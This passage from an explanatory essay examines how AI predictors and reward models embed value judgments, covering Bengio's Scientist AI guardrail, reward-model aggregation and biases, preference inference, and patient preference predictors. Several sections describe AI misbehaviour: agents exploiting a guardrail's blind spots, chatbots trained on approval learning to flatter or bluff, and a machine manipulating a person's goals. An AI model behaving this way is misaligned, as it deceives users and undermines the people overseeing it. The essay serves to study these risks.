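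Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only goals that arise within the predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) repeats these three limits for a general audience. The paper also excludes priors or datasets designed to steer the results, and questions meant to trick the system. The theorem therefore does not cover the manager's waiting-list program, even though the predictor inside it may have no goals.

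Bengio argues on 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics can make an agent safe. An agent trained separately from the guardrail could learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. In later work, LawZero plans to train both together in a single network, so that the agent never learns to exploit questions on which the guardrail is unreliable. The published theorem doesn't cover this plan.

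### Can it know enough without acting?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post on LessWrong, argues that a system that cannot act will understand the world poorly. For example, ice cream sales and drownings rise together, but no amount of sales and drowning data is enough to tell whether banning ice cream would prevent drownings. Finding out requires intervening or making assumptions about causes. The post concludes that developers who let their systems explore will always be ahead of LawZero.

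A reader replied that some assumptions about causes are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. The training data would also include past experiments. The critic answered that a system relying on these would be an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist. Bengio answers the general worry by saying that a good predictor can estimate how much people would learn from each possible experiment, and a guardrail can reject the harmful experiments. This would work, but a program that picks experiments, runs them and feeds back the results follows the same loop as the manager, with a different goal.

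According to the post, a truthful answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might also be a list of steps that includes building an AI agent. Fornasiere and colleagues propose limits that would help. Members of the public could ask only about facts, not about what some agent would do, since asking "what would an expert chemist do in my position?" could get them a recipe. Another copy of the system would estimate the harm from answering. But a person who follows a plan from the system still turns its answer into action, and the plan's quality depends on what she asked for.

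Bengio says that Scientist AI could use the same data, network designs and computing methods as current models, and might reason better because it has to break its arguments into checkable steps. Using it to monitor an equally capable agent would roughly double the computing cost. Wiblin doubted that it would reason better, since companies would presumably be investing more in the idea if it did. Bengio replied that the companies had not yet seen the mathematics and were too busy competing to consider a different method. Experiments will have to settle this, and LawZero has so far published arguments but no results from a trained system.

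### Who decides what counts as harm?

LawZero's treatment of moral claims seems at first to separate prediction cleanly from value judgment. If Ana writes "torture is wrong", the data record that Ana wrote it. Everyone can accept that record, whether or not they think moral claims can be true. Bengio and colleagues limit their guarantee of accuracy to claims that are definitely true or false, and they do not promise that the predictor will discover moral truths.

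However, the design also requires the system to consider whether a claim is true when explaining why somebody made it. The paper treats "Red is the best color" as an expression of preference, with no truth to estimate, while "the Earth is flat" gets a probability. Philosophers disagree about which of these sentences "torture is wrong" resembles. The software can store Ana's sentence without taking a position on this, but to explain the sentence it must take one, by either giving "torture is wrong" a probability or leaving it out.

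The guardrail is a harder problem because it has to estimate the chance of harm, and "harm" is a thick word like "cruel". Bengio says it is essentially impossible to write a formula for harm where people and society are involved. LawZero would instead describe the harm in ordinary language and have the predictor consider several interpretations. If the interpretations conflict, Bengio expects that the estimate will be less certain and that the guardrail will probably reject the request.

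Suppose a cancer patient asks what would happen if she refused chemotherapy, and an honest answer would make her more likely to refuse it. Harm might mean dying sooner than she could have, or it might mean going through treatment she would not have chosen with full information.

| Weight on "dying sooner" | Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 20% |
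| 80% | 14% | 19% |
| 50% | 20% | 17.5% |
| 0% | 30% | 15% |

With α at 0.3, the guardrail withholds the answer in the first two rows and releases it in the last two. The disagreement is about what "harm" means, not about the medical facts. If the predictor gets its weights from how people use the word, a dataset written mostly by people who value long life above choice will produce a guardrail that withholds the answer from this patient. Uncertainty about the word does not always make the guardrail cautious, since with an even split between the two readings it releases an answer that it would block under the first reading alone.

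The predictor's estimate can still pass the test for hidden value judgments, because it would stay the same if LawZero's staff changed their minds about chemotherapy. The estimate combines a prediction of what people mean by "harm" with a prediction of what will happen to the patient. Whoever put the word "harm" in the guardrail's question made the value judgment, by making whether she gets an answer depend on how people commonly use that word.

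The designers could avoid this by naming an event that people can check, such as "more than 100 people die in an attack that used this answer". People would then have made the value judgment openly, and the predictor would only have to forecast deaths. But the guardrail would miss an attack that killed 90 people or blinded a thousand. This problem is much smaller for the disasters that worry LawZero most, because hardly anyone disputes that a million deaths would be a harm. For ordinary medical, legal and political questions, a factual definition leaves too much out, and a broad one requires the predictor to interpret people's values.

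Bengio and colleagues leave it to people to define harm. They say that a definition robust enough to withstand heavy optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they think an imperfect one will do for their purposes, because only the guardrail uses it and training never rewards the predictor for getting around it. That is reasonable as long as the system only answers questions. An agent that searches thousands of plans for one the guardrail will approve would be much more likely to find a harmful plan that the definition misses, which is one reason it matters that the theorem doesn't cover such agents.

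When an audience member asked where human values come into the plan, Bengio answered that deciding right and wrong should be "a social choice", ideally a democratic one, with people setting the red lines. He told 80,000 Hours that society should also set the threshold, based on how much risk it will accept for each kind of harm. In the paper, however, the designer makes both decisions. LawZero hopes that companies will add the guardrail to their existing monitors. No public body has yet agreed on a definition of harm or a value for the threshold α, so the first companies to install the guardrail will have to choose both themselves.

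As with the bank forecasts, making these choices explicit moves the value judgments out of the predictor and into a few lines that outsiders could inspect, if the company publishes them. This keeps prediction separate from value judgment when people can describe the harm in factual terms. But if the question uses a word like "harm", the predictor has to predict what people would count as harm, so part of the judgment moves back into it. The patient asking about chemotherapy could then read the guardrail's threshold and its one-line question without learning whose idea of harm had kept the answer from her.

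## Reward models: predicting what people value

Scientist AI's guardrail has to predict people's values only when its question uses a word like "harm". Reward modelling, which developers use to train chatbots, consists entirely of predicting people's judgments. A *reward model* learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and developers then train another model to get high scores from it. This seems to separate prediction cleanly from value judgment, since people supply all the values and the machine only has to predict them.

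### From comparisons to a score

A backflip is hard to define in a formula but easy to recognise. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do one by repeating these steps:

1. The robot moves about, and a program picks out pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person says which clip in each pair is better.
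3. A reward model adjusts its scores to fit all the comparisons so far.
4. The robot's controller learns by trial and error to do whatever scores well.

After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do backflips one after another and land upright. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently.

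The reward model turns comparisons into scores with the *Bradley-Terry formula*. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If the scores are equal, the chance that a person prefers A is 50 percent. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88 percent. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Training minimises log loss on the comparisons. A reward model is therefore an ordinary forecasting model, and anyone can check its calibration by asking more people which option they prefer.

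In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed the method as a general way to make AI systems do what their users intend. They separated learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it. They set aside the questions of whose preferences the system should follow and how to combine the preferences of different users, and claimed that the method was neutral between ethical views as long as people could supply enough feedback. This claim is reasonable for the case they considered, with one machine and one user. But chatbot developers pool comparisons from many people who disagree, and the formula has to combine them.

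### Sixty people against forty

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B. Sixty slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B. The reward model learns to score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, because the formula gives A a 60 percent chance of being preferred at that difference.

Now suppose A is worth 1 point more than B to each of the 60, and B is worth 10 points more than A to each of the 40. Choosing A gives the 60 a total gain of 60 points and the 40 a total loss of 400. If B were worth 1,000 points more to each of the 40, the comparisons and the scores would be the same. If 99 people out of 100 barely preferred A, its lead would be ln(99), or about 4.6. When people disagree, the score difference measures how many of them prefer an answer, not how much they care.

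The 0.41 is accurate as a prediction, because 60 percent of people do choose A. A developer makes a value judgment when they use the score as a goal, because doing so gives each choice equal weight.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If the chatbot is trained with a reward model based on their choices, it will leave the grant out. This slightly improves the answers for most users but may keep the others from going to college. Siththaranjan and colleagues call income *hidden context*, meaning that it affects people's choices but isn't among the reward model's inputs.

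They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a well-known voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the alternatives. Suppose a third answer, C, is added. The 60 people rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to | Average |
|---|---|---|
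| A | B by 60%, C by 60% | 60% |
| B | A by 40%, C by 100% | 70% |
| C | A by 40%, B by 0% | 20% |

B now ranks first, although 60 percent of people still prefer A to it. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 ahead of A, so the model predicts that only 42 percent would choose A over B. This forecast is wrong because no single set of scores can reproduce all three results. Whoever added C to the comparisons reversed the ranking of A and B, perhaps without meaning to.

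People who understand the rule also have a reason to lie. If the 60 falsely say they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 percent, C's rises to 50, and A wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that reward models rank answers by average utility when hidden context amounts to random noise of the same kind for every answer. But they also prove that no method can recover that ranking in every case from comparisons alone, however many it gets. *Distortion of AI Alignment*, a 2025 paper, studies how far the average utility of a trained model can fall below the best achievable, and finds that even the method with the best possible guarantee can fall well short.

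Some researchers hope to infer the missing intensity from how long people take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) treats a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. But a slow reader with strong views would look almost indifferent. Kaufmann (2025), in *ResponseRank*, accepts that such signals are noisy and uses them only to rank comparisons by their likely strength. Even a perfect measure of intensity would not settle whether 40 strong preferences should outweigh 60 weak ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that deferring to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

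They propose predicting a range of scores for each answer, which shows where people disagree. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut this to 13 percent, while accuracy about helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. This was a good result for safety, but using the bottom of the range comes close to giving a veto to whichever group likes an answer least, so the students might never hear about the grant.

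### Separating goals from mistakes

Even one person's choices can be hard to interpret, because people make mistakes. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that truthfulness was the value people most often asked for, yet users sometimes picked the answer with more errors. Those choices could mean that users missed the errors or that they care less about truth than they say.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that more data would not solve this problem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which represents how she turns her wants into actions, including her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Suppose Ines smokes every day. Even if an observer could already predict everything she will ever do, many different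 combinations of planner and reward function would still explain her behaviour.

| What Ines wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Good health and some pleasure | She gives too much weight to the next five minutes |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | She follows fixed habits |
| Bad health and no pleasure | She pursues the opposite of what she wants, with the same bias |

Each row predicts the same behaviour. Any goal is compatible with any behaviour, because some possible planner would ignore the goal and produce the behaviour anyway. State-dependent utility makes it hard to separate beliefs from wants even in someone perfectly consistent, but here the observer doesn't know how consistent Ines is. A machine designed to help Ines would help her quit if it relied on the first row, buy her cigarettes if it relied on the second, and try to make her ill if it relied on the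 last.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't help either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a line or two to a program for Ines's behaviour gives the second or third row. The first row, which most people would accept, needs a detailed account of her biases. A full account would have to include facts like one from an experiment they mention, in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and did so more for chocolate than for wine. The last row is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the goal and the planner. Choosing the simplest explanation would therefore favour those that explain almost nothing, and would not distinguish Ines's goals from their opposites.

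Part of this argument is informal. The results assume a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the explanation people would accept is much longer than the shortest one. But the burden of proof seems to be on anyone who thinks an observer could pick out the first row by its simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. To choose the first row, an observer needs what they call a *normative assumption*, such as that people seldom want to be ill.

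Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". People guess one another's goals every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions, and a machine might need only a few of them. Leike and colleagues assumed that machines could learn people's intentions from enough examples, since most people can do so and machines already learn other fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between a cat and a dog. This may well be right in practice. It is compatible with the theorem, because the machine would learn people's assumptions about what counts as a mistake from the examples.

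Another reply is to look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand against Bob, who is betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Someone who could read her mind like a computer program could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. But they would first have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards, and those parts aren't labeled.

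An observer could also ask Ines whether she wants to smoke. Her answer is more behaviour to interpret, so he would still have to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants, though most people would accept that assumption.

The Bradley-Terry formula makes an assumption of this kind too. It treats mistakes as random, and more common when two answers are nearly equally good. If people regularly overlook errors in confident answers, the reward model will treat the resulting choices as evidence of what they value. It can still predict which answer they will choose, but it can't learn from their choices alone which ones they would want it to ignore.

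### What reward models turn out to value

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) measured what ten leading reward models favour. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary (at least 128,000 tokens) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models differed widely, even when the same developer had trained them. Several also gave low scores to words for groups of people, and one small model scored "blacks" almost as low as "killers". Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training against harmful answers. If raters mostly saw such words in hateful text and rejected it, a model could learn to penalise the words themselves.

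One developer trained two reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different language models. For a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom". Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found a broader pattern when they tested ten reward models on 27 versions of that question and 27 versions of one about the worst thing ever. For the greatest thing, models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The original language models differed in the same way before any training on preferences.

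The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons, which was not enough for models built on Qwen, a third family. One-word answers are an unusual test because few raters will have compared any, so the scores probably reflect a reward model's defaults when the comparisons provide little guidance. Those defaults still matter because users constantly ask chatbots questions that no rater has seen. Christian and colleagues call the choice of starting model "as much a consideration of values as of performance".

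Reward models also match some people's opinions better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven models, most from around 2023, with answers to American opinion surveys. The models best matched the answers of people from the South who had less formal education. Overall agreement varied between models, but the ranking of groups by agreement was fairly consistent. Describing a group in the prompt did not reliably bring a model closer to that group's views.

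Developers usually choose reward models by their scores on a general benchmark, which is a poor guide to their social biases. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. Leading models preferred sentences that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but they also preferred sentences that fitted stereotypes about gender and jobs. These two tendencies can cancel out in an average and make a model look neutral. Models with higher benchmark scores did better on race and religion but, if anything, slightly worse on gender.

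The same study shows how much a measured "value" can depend on the prompt. In a test of everyday morality, one leading model scored the acceptable action above the unacceptable one in only 39 percent of pairs. When the researchers added an instruction to the prompt, the figure rose to 99.6 percent. The model had evidently learned what people find acceptable, but its scores reflected this only when the prompt included the instruction.

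### When approval becomes the goal

A reward model can predict that people will choose a flattering answer without endorsing flattery, just as a pollster can predict that a party will win without supporting it. The prediction would be the same if everyone at the company hated flattery, so it passes the test for hidden value judgments. But once the company trains a chatbot to maximise the model's score, it has endorsed flattery in practice, even if its staff dislike it. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that people should always ask for whom a system is aligned and what is given up to align it, and considers this a matter of governance more than engineering.

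Training can also turn a divided opinion into a nearly uniform answer. In the standard theory, which Christian and colleagues set out in their 2026 paper, the chance that the trained chatbot gives an answer is proportional to

(chance before training) × e^(β × score)

where β says how strongly training pursues the score. Suppose a chatbot used to give A and B equally often, and A's lead is the 0.41 from the 60 people and the 40.

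| β | How often the trained chatbot gives A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

People are as divided as before, but at the highest β nearly all of them get A. The developer can't determine from their comparisons which β to use.

Training a chatbot to maximise a reward model's scores also steers it towards answers the model overrates. Suppose the true values of 1,000 possible answers lie between 0 and 4, and a reward model scores 990 of them perfectly but overrates 10 clever bluffs by 5 points. Its average error is only 0.05, so it would do very well on a test with randomly chosen answers. But the bluffs get the ten highest scores, so a chatbot trained hard enough on those scores will learn to bluff.

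Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in the video game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so its rallies never ended. They concluded that people should keep giving feedback as the program learns. This corrects only the errors that people notice, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* warns that users who pick answers with more errors may be making models less truthful without knowing it. The same paper cites research in which language models were well calibrated before they were trained on human feedback and often overconfident afterward. Training a model on what people approve of can therefore make its forecasts less reliable.

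The bias can concern the user as well as the answer. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. That alone might not affect a chatbot, because a common training method compares only answers to the same prompt, so a bonus given to all of them cancels out. But each answer also scored slightly higher with the prompt it was written for, which rewards a chatbot for adapting its answers to race and gender. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that optimising pictures for a reward model's score changed the mix of people in them.

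A reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons can satisfy consequence invariance, since nothing rewards it for its effects. But a machine that acts on its estimates of what people want can be rewarded for its effects, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that it may do best by changing the person. Suppose leaving Ines alone is worth 0.50, and the machine could instead turn her into someone who contentedly watches television all day. It thinks there is a 5 percent chance that this new behaviour would show what she really wants, in which case her new life would be worth 1. Otherwise her old goals still count, and by those goals her new life is worth 0.48. The expected value of changing her is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.48, or 0.506, so the machine changes her. Ruling this out requires a judgment about which influences on a person are legitimate, and the machine cannot learn that from how she behaves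 afterwards.

### Values in writing

Developers can instead write down what they want. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares answers using a list of written principles, which replaces many of the comparisons people would have made. This differs less from ordinary reward modelling than it sounds because, as Christian and colleagues note in their 2025 paper, human raters also have to interpret guidelines from the developer. Both methods then turn the comparisons into a training goal.

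A written principle can state in one sentence a condition that a choice between two answers can't express. For example, some people in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* wanted chatbots to avoid certain behaviour by default but allow it on request, or to adapt to the user's age. Developers can also use principles to overrule popular mistakes. If 60 percent of raters prefer a confident answer with an error in it to a correct one, a reward model learns to favour the answer with the error, but a developer who has written that accuracy comes first can reject that answer. Outsiders can read the principle and object to it, which is much harder with a neural network's score.

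But far fewer people write the principles than rate answers, and the principles still need interpretation. Suppose two of them are to be honest and to be kind, and a user asks about her dull, unpublished novel. The model has to decide how blunt it can be while still being kind, probably by predicting how people use the word "kind". If the developer doesn't rank the two principles, training determines their ranking, and the difference between models built on Llama and Gemma suggests that the result could depend on which model the developer started with.

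### What would the patient have wanted?

Medicine has a version of this problem with only one person's values to predict. Suppose Dan has a severe stroke, can't communicate and has never written down his wishes. In many countries, whoever decides for him must follow *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual question (what would Dan choose if he could?) and a moral claim (others should act on that choice). The moral claim rests on respect for decisions he was once able to make, so it gives no guidance about a baby, who has never had views on medical treatment.

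When relatives answer the factual question of what a patient would choose, they are wrong in roughly a third of cases, and *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that many find the task very stressful. To help, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, attitudes and the treatment they would want in imaginary situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would choose.

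Suppose 70 percent of people like Dan say they would refuse to be kept on a ventilator for months. Even if this figure is right, what his doctors should do also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. They may think that letting him die when he would have wanted treatment is four times as bad as ventilating him when he would have refused. In that case, by the usual threshold rule, they should withdraw the ventilator only if the chance that he would refuse is above 80 percent. At 70 percent they should continue, although he would probably have refused.

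Critics also object to deciding about Dan from his age, race or income, which are not reasons he would give himself. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose a language model trained on material from the patient's own life, which might include his emails or social media posts. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the idea. Both are risks. If Dan never wrote about anything like a ventilator, the model has little to go on, and if he wrote clearly that he didn't want one, his family could read that themselves. A model would be most useful between these extremes, where he left many hints that nobody has time to collect. Researchers can't easily tell how well it would do there, because they can test it only on people who are able to answer, and people may answer an imaginary question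 differently from a real one.

Better predictions would not end the disagreement over which standard to use. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* contrasts substituted judgment with a *best interests* standard, which favours whatever most promotes the patient's well-being. If Dan would refuse a treatment that would give him ten good years, the two standards conflict, and predicting his refusal more accurately only makes the conflict clearer.

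Dan might also have wanted his sister to decide, even knowing that she would guess wrong more often than a computer. A good enough model could predict that preference too, and his doctors would then respect his wishes by ignoring the model's other answers and letting her decide.
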